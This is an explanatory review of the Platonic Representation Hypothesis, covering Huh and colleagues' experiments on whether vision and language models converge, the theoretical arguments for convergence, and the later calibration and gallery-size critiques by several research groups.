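The second experiment compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. At every layer, the researchers took a vision model's summary vector for each image and averaged a language model's activations over the tokens of each caption. They then computed mutual kNN with $k=10$ for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer and kept the highest score.

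The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. Huh and colleagues scored each one by how well it predicted about four million tokens of web text. Agreement with vision models rose roughly linearly with this score, and better vision models also agreed more with language models. Agreement was higher for CLIP, a vision model that learns from images paired with captions, and it fell after further training on image classification alone.

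The highest agreement was 0.16 out of 1, so on average the two networks shared 1.6 of an image's ten nearest neighbours. A single pair of unrelated representations would score about 0.01 by chance. Choosing the best of many layer pairs raises the chance score by an amount that can't be determined from the raw score, and researchers have since disputed how much of the trend remains after correcting for this.

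The result also depended on how the researchers measured it. They found no strong sign of agreement when they used only the language model's last token. When they first tried CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. To see why, they built a score with an adjustable number of neighbours, which equals CKA when every input counts as a neighbour and approaches mutual kNN when few do. The trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours.

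Huh and colleagues defend using a local measure by arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is reasonable for some purposes, but there was little sign that better vision and language models agreed more on the overall geometry.

They also found that language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions, did better on one test of common sense and one of school mathematics. Larger language models tend to do better on all these measures, so the correlation does not show that agreement with vision models improves test performance.

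Huh and colleagues also tested the effect of caption detail. They took a dataset of images with very detailed descriptions and used a language model to summarise each description at several lengths. Longer captions gave higher agreement between language and vision models, which supports the idea that short captions limit agreement by leaving out most of what is in the picture. But longer captions also provide more tokens to average, which may produce a more stable vector, so the extra visual detail may not explain the whole increase.

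### Why might networks converge?

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence. The first is the number of tasks a model is trained on. Each training example and task rules out some representations, so fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. Predicting the next word is in effect many tasks, since knowledge of grammar, geography, arithmetic and much else improves the predictions.

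The second pressure is model capacity. If some representation is best for a given objective, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Two small networks may settle on different approximations, while two large ones both get close to the optimum. The argument assumes that such an optimum exists and, for networks trained on different objectives, that their optima are similar.

Capacity alone could make networks' representations diverge, because a larger network can fit the same data in many more complicated ways. The third pressure, simplicity bias, is meant to counter this. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency strengthens with size. If so, large networks would share their simplest features first, which are also the features that Lampinen and colleagues found to dominate similarity scores.

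The experiments don't separate the effects of these pressures, since they used existing models, and larger models have usually also seen more data. Having fewer solutions also doesn't necessarily make them similar. Adding tasks never excludes rotated copies of a network, since the next layer can undo the rotation. The first pressure can therefore favour a shared arrangement of inputs without favouring any particular directions.

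### The contravariance principle

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had already proposed the idea behind the first pressure. Their contravariance principle is that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can solve it. They were trying to explain why artificial networks resemble brains. Many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort real photographs into a thousand categories. Any two systems that succeed at the harder task are therefore more likely to be alike, whether they are networks or brains.

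In this form the principle is close to a tautology, and it does not specify how alike the survivors must be. *Contravariance Theory*, by Yamins and Aran Nayebi, gives an exact version for networks whose non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Suppose that one linear map (plus a shift) turns network A's values into network B's just before the non-linear step of a layer, and another does the same at the next layer. Under the theorem, every neuron of A whose non-linearity the task uses must then have its own matching neuron in B, up to scale.

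ReLU makes this possible because it bends a neuron's output at the point where its input crosses zero. If A has a neuron that bends where $a_1=0$, and B's rotated version bends where $a_1=a_2$, no later linear map can move one bend onto the other. The non-linear step therefore removes the freedom to rotate that the multitask argument allows. *Contravariance Theory* measures a task's difficulty by the smallest number $m$ of neurons whose non-linearity a layer must use to solve it. In a layer with $d$ neurons, at least a fraction $m/d$ must have partners. For example, if the task needs 60 neurons in a layer of 100, at least 60% of the layer's neurons have partners.

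A second theorem shows that if two networks match linearly at their last layer, their earlier layers must also match, neuron by neuron, except at a vanishingly small fraction of all possible weight settings.

The backwards theorem requires that networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no neuron in a layer duplicates what the others do, and that training does not lead them into the exceptional cases. Yamins and Nayebi leave both conditions for future work to check, and it is doubtful that large networks meet the first. For Transformers, the theorems match attention heads and the neurons inside each block, but they show only a linear match in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. They therefore do not establish whether two networks share particular directions in the residual stream, where interpretability researchers often train SAEs.

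### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A related idea from AI alignment research predicts that systems will share concepts, particularly human ones. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, begins with physical examples. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. In a box of gas, collisions soon erase all information about where each molecule started, and only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain predictable.

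Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of minds and machines learn roughly the same summaries.

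If all three hold, an analyst could expect to find concepts such as "tree" or "car" in any capable network that learns about the physical world. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is weaker in this respect because it concerns how networks arrange inputs relative to one another, and does not require the arrangement to divide into concepts people would recognise.

The main published critique is by Jenner, Lang and Chan, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). They found the general idea plausible and worth studying, but pointed out that no theorem yet implied that different systems learn the same abstractions, or that abstractions come in separate units. For example, one system might track a gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. There are infinitely many such sums, and there was no mathematical reason to treat speed and temperature as the natural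 choice. An interpretability researcher faces the same problem when choosing among directions in activation space.

They also showed that the proposed definitions depend on how one describes a system. The definitions are based on redundant information, which one can recover from several parts of the system. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. Their positions contain redundant information, because either position reveals which side both particles are on. But the system has no redundant information if one describes it by the centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory doesn't determine which is right.

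Another objection is that two systems may hold the same information in forms that are hard to translate between. For example, a cryptographic one-way function can scramble a message so that the result determines the original exactly, but nobody can recover the original in practice. The two versions contain the same information, but an interpretability researcher trying to read a network's concepts could not use the scrambled one.

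Jenner and colleagues also worried that almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, nobody had run a major experiment, even though Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical. They considered the existing evidence from machine learning mixed. For instance, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks of the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations for a set of algebraic tasks.

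### A derivation of convergence

Besides listing pressures towards convergence, Huh and colleagues derived it for an idealised world, though they offer the result as only one candidate for the shared representation. In this world, reality is a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into a picture, and a writer turns it into a caption. Both mappings are one-to-one, meaning that an event always gives the same picture and the same caption, and no two events share either.

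Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that two records close together in time are $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ be the overall frequency of $a$. A contrastive learner receives pairs of records. A share $p$ of them are "positive" pairs, which occurred close together, and the rest are "negative" pairs, whose members were drawn separately at random. The learner assigns each record a vector $f(a)$ and uses the dot product $f(a)\cdot f(b)$ as its estimate of the log odds that a pair is positive. By Bayes's rule, the best possible estimate is

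$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}}_{\text{PMI}(a,b)}+\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive when two things occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict, negative when they do so less often, and zero when they are independent. The last term, $c$, is the same for every pair. Training therefore pushes the learner's kernel, its table of dot products, towards the table of PMI values plus $c$.

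Because recording is one-to-one, the pictures of two events occur together exactly as often as the events do, and so do their captions. For events $z_a$ and $z_b$ with pictures $x_a,x_b$ and captions $y_a,y_b$,

$$f_{\text{img}}(x_a)\cdot f_{\text{img}}(x_b)-c_{\text{img}}=\text{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=f_{\text{txt}}(y_a)\cdot f_{\text{txt}}(y_b)-c_{\text{txt}}.$$

The image learner and the text learner reach the same kernel, up to a constant, without ever seeing each other's data.

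For example, suppose there are only three events, seeing a gull, a boat or a parrot, and each makes up a third of all records. The table shows how often each combination appears in 30 pairs of events that occurred close together.

| | Gull | Boat | Parrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gull** | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Boat** | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| **Parrot** | 1 | 1 | 8 |

If the events were unrelated, every cell would contain $30\times\frac13\times\frac13=3.33$. With natural logarithms, the PMI of gull and boat is $\log(4/3.33)=0.18$, and the PMI of gull and parrot is $\log(1/3.33)=-1.20$. If 10 of every 13 training pairs are positive, the constant is $\log(10/3)=1.20$. The ideal dot products are then 1.39 for gull and boat, and 0 for gull and parrot. The ideal dot product of an event with itself is 1.61 for the gull and the boat, and 2.08 for the parrot.

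### What the kernel leaves open

Many sets of vectors have these dot products. Two such sets are below, one for an image learner and one for a text learner, each with three neurons.

| Event | Image learner | Text learner |
|---|---|---|
| Gull | (1.27, 0, 0) | (0.90, 0.90, 0) |
| Boat | (1.09, 0.64, 0) | (0.32, 1.23, 0) |
| Parrot | (0, 0, 1.44) | (0, 0, 1.44) |

Apart from rounding, both learners have solved their task perfectly and have identical kernels. But the image learner's second neuron responds only to boats, and the text learner has no neuron like it. The derivation determines the kernel, which determines the vectors only up to a rotation or reflection. The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect both learners to represent boats along a single neuron, or to use any particular set of directions as their units.

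The derivation nevertheless predicts more similarity than the experiments found. The constant cancels in the distance between two vectors, so two ideal learners would agree on every distance, and their RSA and CKA would both be 1. The experiments found a clear trend only for nearest neighbours and a very weak one for CKA, so real networks are either far from this ideal or converging for some other reason.

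Part of the difference may come from the assumptions about training. The derivation is about learners that judge whether two records belong together, but the language models in the main experiment learn to predict the next token. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive training also picks up which things occur together, but they do not extend the proof to it. Vectors with exactly the right dot products also need not exist. Huh and colleagues prove that they exist if the world is smooth enough. They acknowledge that this condition is somewhat strict, but expect an approximate match to be enough.

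The step from pictures to captions fails without one-to-one recording. Suppose the writer calls both the gull and the parrot "a bird". Then "bird" and "boat" make up 5 of every 30 pairs in each order, "bird" makes up two-thirds of the records, and the PMI of bird and boat is $\log(0.167/0.222)=-0.29$. Birds and boats therefore occur together less often than chance in the captions, although gulls and boats occur together more often than chance in the pictures, with a PMI of 0.18. The text learner must also give the gull and the parrot the same vector, while the image learner places them at right angles. More data and a larger text model would not help, because the captions don't contain the distinction.

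The two sources must also record the same events at the same rates. If people photograph gulls near boats but rarely write about the two together, the tables differ even when every caption is perfect.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted which pixel colours occur near each other in a set of small photographs, computed the PMI, and placed the colours in three dimensions so that frequent neighbours were close together. They also placed 20 colour words in three dimensions, using the distances between a language model's representations of them. Both layouts roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour, which shows that pictures and text can contain similar statistics about colour. But the researchers computed the image statistics directly, so the test doesn't show that vision networks learn them.

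### The limitations Huh and colleagues list

Huh and colleagues say that their argument strictly holds only for data that records the world one-to-one. They note that words may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that a picture may not be able to express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which two networks agree only as far as their inputs share information and their capacity allows. This would fit the caption experiment, but it is harder to refute, since almost any low score could be attributed to missing information.

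"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" notes that robotics has no standard way of representing the world comparable to those for images and text, partly because expensive, slow hardware limits the data. Systems built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structures or keeping a car in its lane, might never converge, because shortcuts may work better for them than a general model of reality.

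Another limitation is that researchers' choices could make networks alike even if other kinds of intelligence were possible. Researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware. These preferences raise the probability of convergence if the hypothesis is false, so convergence is weaker evidence for the hypothesis even when the measurements are accurate.

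Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers still debate how to measure alignment. They leave open whether a score of 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

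## Does the convergence survive corrected measurement?

A score of 0.16 is hard to judge without knowing what unrelated representations would score, and what two good models of the same kind of data would score. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Gröger and colleagues worked out the score expected by chance and concluded that part of the reported convergence was an artifact of measurement. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used pairs of models of the same kind of data for comparison, and concluded that the agreement between vision and language models is real but coarse. Other researchers have since disputed parts of both conclusions.

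### Wide layers look alike by chance

Suppose that two networks have nothing in common, and that every activation in each is an independent random number from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance 1. Linear CKA compares the two tables of dot products for $n$ inputs. On the diagonal, where each input meets itself, every entry is about $d$, the width of the layer. The remaining entries, roughly $n^2$ of them, are random numbers of typical size $\sqrt d$, as often negative as positive. When CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, the diagonals contribute about $nd^2$ and the other products cancel on average. The denominator squares each table's own entries, so nothing cancels there, and it comes to about $nd^2+n^2d$. Therefore

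$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, the number that Huh and colleagues used, two networks full of random numbers score 0.2 at width 256, 0.5 at width 1,024 and 0.8 at width 4,096. They would appear to converge as they got wider, because a random vector is much more similar to itself than to other random vectors, and in very wide layers both tables contain little besides each input's similarity to itself.

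Wide layers inflate measured CKA even when the networks really are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two Gaussian representations share some fixed part of their variation, measured CKA still rises towards 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays the same. For example, if the networks share half the variance of every activation, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, but with 1,024 inputs it is about 0.40 at width 256 and 0.85 at width 4,096.

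Real activations are not independent random numbers, but Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula that covers any pair of representations. If one shuffles the inputs of one network so that the pairs no longer match, the average CKA is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{p_X\,p_Y}}{n-1},\qquad p=\frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\dots},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of a layer's principal components. The number $p$ is the layer's effective dimension, and it equals 50 for a layer that varies equally along 50 directions, however many neurons it has. Two such layers would have a chance level of about 0.05 on 1,024 inputs, compared with 0.8 for Gaussian noise in 4,096 neurons. Real layers are therefore usually inflated less than random ones of the same width, but by an amount that differs from layer to layer.

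Mutual kNN has no such problem, since its chance level does not depend on width.

### The best of many layer pairs

Reporting only the best layer pair, as Huh and colleagues did, also inflates the score. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 give 384 pairs, and the highest of 384 noisy scores will usually exceed a typical one. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of four would average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper models still have more pairs to choose from.

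Gröger and colleagues built fake models whose layers contained only random noise. The best CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for those with two. Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper, and both differences raise their raw scores regardless of what the models have learned.

### Null calibration step by step

As a correction, Gröger and colleagues propose rerunning the whole analysis on mismatched data to see how high the scores get. Suppose a vision model and a language model have two layers each, which gives four layer pairs.

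| Pairing of images and captions | Layer pair 1 | Layer pair 2 | Layer pair 3 | Layer pair 4 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

1. Compute the score for every layer pair with the true pairing, and keep the best, 0.52.
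2. Reassign the captions to images at random, using the same reassignment for every layer of the language model. Recompute all four scores and again keep the best.
3. Repeat this $K$ times. Here $K=4$.
4. Put the true result and the shuffled results in order: 0.36, 0.37, 0.38, 0.40, 0.52. Choose a tolerated rate of false alarms, $\alpha$, and take as the threshold the value in position $(1-\alpha)(K+1)$, rounded up. With $\alpha=0.2$ this is the fourth value, 0.40.
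5. Rescale so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. The calibrated score is $(0.52-0.40)/(1-0.40)=0.20$. Any score below the threshold becomes 0.

Now suppose a pair of larger models has a raw score of 0.60, but shuffling gives a threshold of 0.55. The calibrated score is $0.05/0.45=0.11$, so it went down with size even though the raw score went up.

Four shuffles are too few for real use. Gröger and colleagues used 200 in their tests on synthetic data, with $\alpha=0.05$. Keeping the best score within each shuffle corrects for depth. When they instead calibrated every layer pair separately and then took the best, some inflation remained. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames of one video, the shuffling has to account for the groups.

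A positive calibrated score shows that the pairing of images with captions matters, but not why. Two models that only separated animals from buildings would also get a positive score.

### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, using 204 pairs drawn from 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language models' ranking by capability. Calibration lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance, converted to a similarity score. For mutual kNN, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

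They say calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size, which is a little too strong given a correlation of 0.45. The drop after calibration is still large, but it matters less for Huh and colleagues' main experiment, which used mutual kNN, than for later studies that reported convergence on global measures.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only inputs close to each other. After calibration, it showed no agreement between the modalities. So the models agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how far away they were. In a test with videos and their descriptions, calibrated CKA again showed no trend. Mutual kNN rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two larger video models.

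From these results they propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging to "shared local neighborhood relationships". The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, whose *Categories* discusses things defined by their relation to other things. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, since networks with the same geometry also have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. Gröger and colleagues see their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, and say their results give calibrated evidence for or against convergence but do not prove it either way.

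### Neighbours in a larger gallery

An input's nearest neighbours depend on which other inputs are in the collection. Suppose a collection of 1,024 photographs contains eleven of birds. Any two models that group birds together will give each bird the same ten neighbours and score perfectly on the birds. A million photographs with the same proportion of birds would contain about ten thousand of them, and a bird's ten nearest neighbours might share its species in one model and its pose in the other.

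Koepke and colleagues tested whether the agreement survives in such a denser collection. They kept the same 1,024 images and captions as queries but used DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA to find their neighbours in larger galleries (the sets of inputs to search), one with a million Wikipedia pairs and one with 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of web images and text. The neighbours did get closer. The average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 in the small gallery to 0.91 in the gallery of a million for DINOv2, and from 0.50 to 0.76 for OpenLLaMA.

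Mutual kNN with $k=10$ fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. On the smaller set, the two models shared on average between one and two of an image's ten nearest neighbours. On the larger set, they shared about one neighbour for every twelve images. With $k=1$ the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Both final scores are far above chance, which is less than one in a million for $k=10$ in the largest gallery. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a 1% overlap is evidence of partial agreement, however unlikely it would be by chance.

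Pairs of models from the same modality were also tested on the same galleries, to check whether the falling score was a defect of the measure. These pairs, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Two vision models can therefore agree on fine distinctions among millions of images, while a vision model and a language model mostly do not.

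The score did not fall when they kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the gallery as it grew. This is their main argument against the Aristotelian hypothesis. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived calibration covers a region that would hold 10,000 images in a gallery of a million. They read this as agreement about broad categories, which one would expect from models trained on overlapping internet data. In the gallery of a million, stronger language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 on the ten nearest neighbours, but they still did on the nearest 1%.

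Part of this disagreement is about the word "local". Gröger and colleagues apply it to measures based only on neighbours, and Koepke and colleagues to neighbourhoods that are a tiny share of the data. The calibrated result holds at the scale Gröger and colleagues measured, but it doesn't extend to finer ones.

Koepke and colleagues found the same decline for text with video and for text with audio, in galleries of up to 100,000. They also added up to 12 synthetic images per caption or 11 generated captions per image. This broke the one-to-one pairing of images and captions that Huh and colleagues' derivation depends on, and mutual kNN fell again. They treat the drop as a limitation of the measure, since an image's nearest neighbour may now be another image of the same caption, which has no counterpart among the texts.

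### The same-modality ceiling

To find out what the modalities do share, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, which are labeled with 1,000 categories, and captions of up to 500 words written by Google's Gemini model. They used the agreement between good vision models as the ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of that ceiling in CKA but only 51–58% in RSA, computed here with a rank correlation. Two vision models from different families had an RSA of about 0.82, and two from the same family about 0.95.

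The gap between the two percentages is consistent with CKA giving large components heavy weight. Koepke and colleagues reduced both representations to their largest few components, then added the rest step by step. RSA between the modalities was highest, at 0.75, with three components, which carry 80% of CKA's weight, and fell to 0.55 with all of them. They argue that the smaller components are not noise, because including them keeps raising each model's agreement with its own full representation. But adding noise would also raise that agreement, because the full representation includes the noise. Better evidence is that agreement between two vision models stayed flat as the smaller components were added, whereas noise should have lowered it along with the agreement between modalities.

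They summarize this as the modalities agreeing on a coarse layout and differing in the fine detail. The breakdown by category fits this only roughly. Among images of the same category, the RSA between modalities reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling. Between the averages of whole categories it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Both percentages are higher than the 51–58% for all the images at once. So some of the mismatch must lie in how individual images from different categories relate to each other, and not in fine distinctions within categories.

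Longer captions improved the agreement between vision and language models, as Huh and colleagues had found, but the gain stopped at 100–250 words. Language models agreed well with one another at every caption length, so the gap between vision and language models doesn't come only from details that the captions omit. Koepke and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as having different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the separate perceptual worlds of different animals.

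### Which inputs are related, and how far apart

You et al. dispute the Aristotelian hypothesis on different grounds, objecting that mutual kNN and CKA differ in more than scale. On the same 204 pairs of models, they therefore compared mutual kNN with a global score that also ignores distances, the share of edges that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common.

After calibration with 500 shuffles, all 204 pairs scored above chance on both neighbours and trees, and larger models generally scored higher on both. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You and colleagues conclude that convergence is not limited to local neighbourhoods.

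Then they made distances count. Each neighbour or link that two models shared received a weight of

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X-\log \tilde D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. A link that is 20% longer in one model than in the other has a weight of 0.83 at $\tau=1$, 0.16 at $\tau=0.1$ and almost nothing at $\tau=0.01$. The calibrated scores dropped accordingly. At $\tau=0.1$, neighbours kept 39% of their original score and trees 35%, and at $\tau=0.01$ both kept less than 6%.

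The drop shows little, because a stricter test always lowers the score. It matters more that the trend with model size also flattened, at both scales. Larger models agreed more on which inputs belong together, but the evidence that they agreed more on the distances weakened as the test required more exact agreement. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and text models. You and colleagues conclude that the important distinction is between relations and distances, and that scale matters mainly under the strictest tests.

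### Is the tree really global?

Shi and colleagues point out that the shortest tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the earlier six-word example of mutual kNN, four of the tree's five links join a word to its nearest neighbour (cat–dog, dog–wolf, car–van and van–tram). Only the fifth, from wolf to car, gives any information about how the animals lie relative to the vehicles.

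Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared between trees, across 136 pairs of vision and language models, were nearest-neighbour links. The tree overlap that You and colleagues measured is therefore mostly the overlap of single nearest neighbours, which explains the high correlation between their two scores. The case for global convergence of relations rests on a small part of the tree, the remaining links that bridge groups. These links agreed more often than expected by chance in at least 93% of the pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

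### Ordering the criteria

Shi and colleagues arrange these studies' tests in a lattice to explain why the studies reach different conclusions. Each test, or criterion, consists of a relation between inputs, a tolerance, a scale (such as ten neighbours out of 1,024), and a protocol for choosing layers and calibrating. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second.

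If two models agree exactly on all distances, they also agree on the distances up to an overall scale, which is what a perfect CKA requires. Agreement up to scale implies agreement on the order of the distances from shortest to longest, which in turn implies agreement on each input's nearest neighbours and on the shortest tree. Neither of these last two tests is stronger than the other. For example, two models can agree on every input's closest neighbours and still connect the resulting groups in a different order. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims the strongest form of agreement, since Huh and colleagues' idealised learners agree on all distances, but their evidence from mutual kNN concerns one of the weakest.

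The arrangement helps sort claims but doesn't settle which are true. To find out, Shi and colleagues ran their own experiments, and two of the results weaken the earlier conclusions.

When a researcher calibrates the best score over all layers, the threshold follows the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair where the models agree most. Suppose one layer pair scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.56 with a chance level of 0.55. The best score is 0.56, the threshold is about 0.55, and the calibrated score is 0.02. Calibrating the first pair alone would give 0.44.

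To see how much this matters, Shi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models, within each of four families of language models.

| Language models | Trend in best CKA, raw | Trend in best CKA, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend vanished or reversed in the three families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the score. It survived in Pythia, where the chance level grew more slowly than the score. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that Gröger and colleagues have not ruled out global convergence, and that the question remains open. However, the evidence is thin because they had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1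 and OpenLLaMA, and three sizes can fall into a perfect order by chance one time in six.

The other result affects mutual kNN as well. Huh and colleagues clip unusually large activations before comparing models and then scale every vector to the same length. After subtracting the chance level, the trends at the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual kNN with clipping, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. So in at least one model family, a preprocessing choice that has little to do with the hypothesis can determine whether larger models appear more similar or less similar to vision models.

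Shi and colleagues also repeated the test on galleries of 256 to 16,384 images from COCO, a set of captioned photographs. Each time the gallery doubled, mutual kNN with $k=10$ fell by about a third between vision and language models and by about 14% between two vision models. It hardly changed between two copies of Pythia trained from different random seeds. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse that Koepke and colleagues reported at least partly to the finer scale of the comparison. Koepke and colleagues had said much the same, so the two groups differ mainly in emphasis. The slower decline between two vision models supports the claim that vision and language models organise fine detail differently.

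### Could the distances differ harmlessly?

Two models might put all distances in the same order but differ in their sizes. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in an idealised world like the one in Huh and colleagues' derivation. They consider two contrastive learners with different training objectives. As the data grow, the squared distances in one approach $2(1-e^{-D/2t})$, where $D$ is the squared distance in the other and $t$ is a constant of training. With $t=0.5$, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become about 0.79 and 1.73. The two learners then have identical neighbours and trees, but CKA stays below 1 no matter how much data they see. In this world the Aristotelian pattern would reflect only a difference in scale, and the underlying relations would be the same.

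Real models did not behave like this. Shi and colleagues fitted the distances of one pretrained model to those of another, first with a straight line and then with any curve that preserves order. The curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch than the line did. The rest of the mismatch is a real difference in which inputs the models place closer together. They also trained image networks with the two objectives, and all 64 pairs failed their test even on nearest neighbours, contrary to a prediction they had recorded before the experiment.

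### Does the trend continue with newer models?

Huh and colleagues predicted that stronger language models would agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues extended the original experiment to 55 language models and looked at those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the original comparison, on at least one benchmark. They fitted a line to the older models and used $R^2$ to measure how well it predicted the newer ones. A value of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the newer models' average, and a negative value is worse than that.

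On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, $R^2$ was between −1.75 and −0.58. Excluding models with extra training to follow instructions or to reason made it worse. $R^2$ was 0.30 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.49 on the prediction of Wikipedia text, so the old trend partly continued there. But those measures are close to what language models train on, and recent models score near the maximum on them. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the trend is saturating.

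In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that the Wikipedia captions in the original experiment affected its result, because they are short and noisy. DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, careful descriptions written by people, gives a language model much more information.

| | Koepke and colleagues | Herbst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
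| Language models | 55, from BLOOMZ to recent releases | 21, from six families |
| Vision model | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
| Captions | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, CC3M (short, machine-written), DOCCI |
| Scale | 10 neighbours out of 1,024 | 10 neighbours out of 1,024 |
| Test | Does a line fitted to older models predict newer ones? | Does agreement correlate with capability across all the models? |

Herbst and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its correlation with mutual kNN was 0.66 on DOCCI, 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, and 0.26 on CC3M, where it was not statistically significant. Calibration did not change the DOCCI correlation. To check whether the length of the DOCCI captions explained that result, they had a language model cut the captions to about 10% of their length, and the correlation was still 0.59. They conclude that the trend persists as long as the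 captions are clean and informative.

The two findings are compatible, because a line fitted to older models can overshoot the newer ones, as Koepke and colleagues found, even if stronger models still agree somewhat more with vision models overall. Herbst and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation even on the Wikipedia captions. Both groups also found no continuing trend on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and Herbst and colleagues suggest that mathematical skill depends less on knowledge that pictures and text share. Their disagreement is therefore about tests of general knowledge such as MMLU.

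The clean-caption explanation is plausible but not established. DOCCI also has different photographs, and nobody has added noise to its captions to see whether the trend disappears. With only 21 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.66 runs from about 0.32 to 0.85, which includes the 0.46 on Wikipedia. Herbst and colleagues kept ten neighbours out of 1,024, so their result is about the coarse scale, where Koepke and colleagues also found that stronger models agree more. It doesn't show that newer models agree on finer distinctions.

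### What all sides accept

These researchers agree that a raw CKA score, especially the highest across many layers, is weak evidence of whether larger models are more alike. They also agree that separately trained vision and language models share something. No study found that the agreement on neighbours was due to chance. In Herbst and colleagues' comparison, the best pairs of separately trained models scored above 0.3 on well-captioned photographs, slightly higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn to match images with their captions.

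That agreement is well below the level of about 0.5 that models of the same modality reached in the same comparison, and it is weaker for distances than for neighbours. Researchers still disagree about whether it will keep growing, but nobody in this debate claims that today's models already share one representation.

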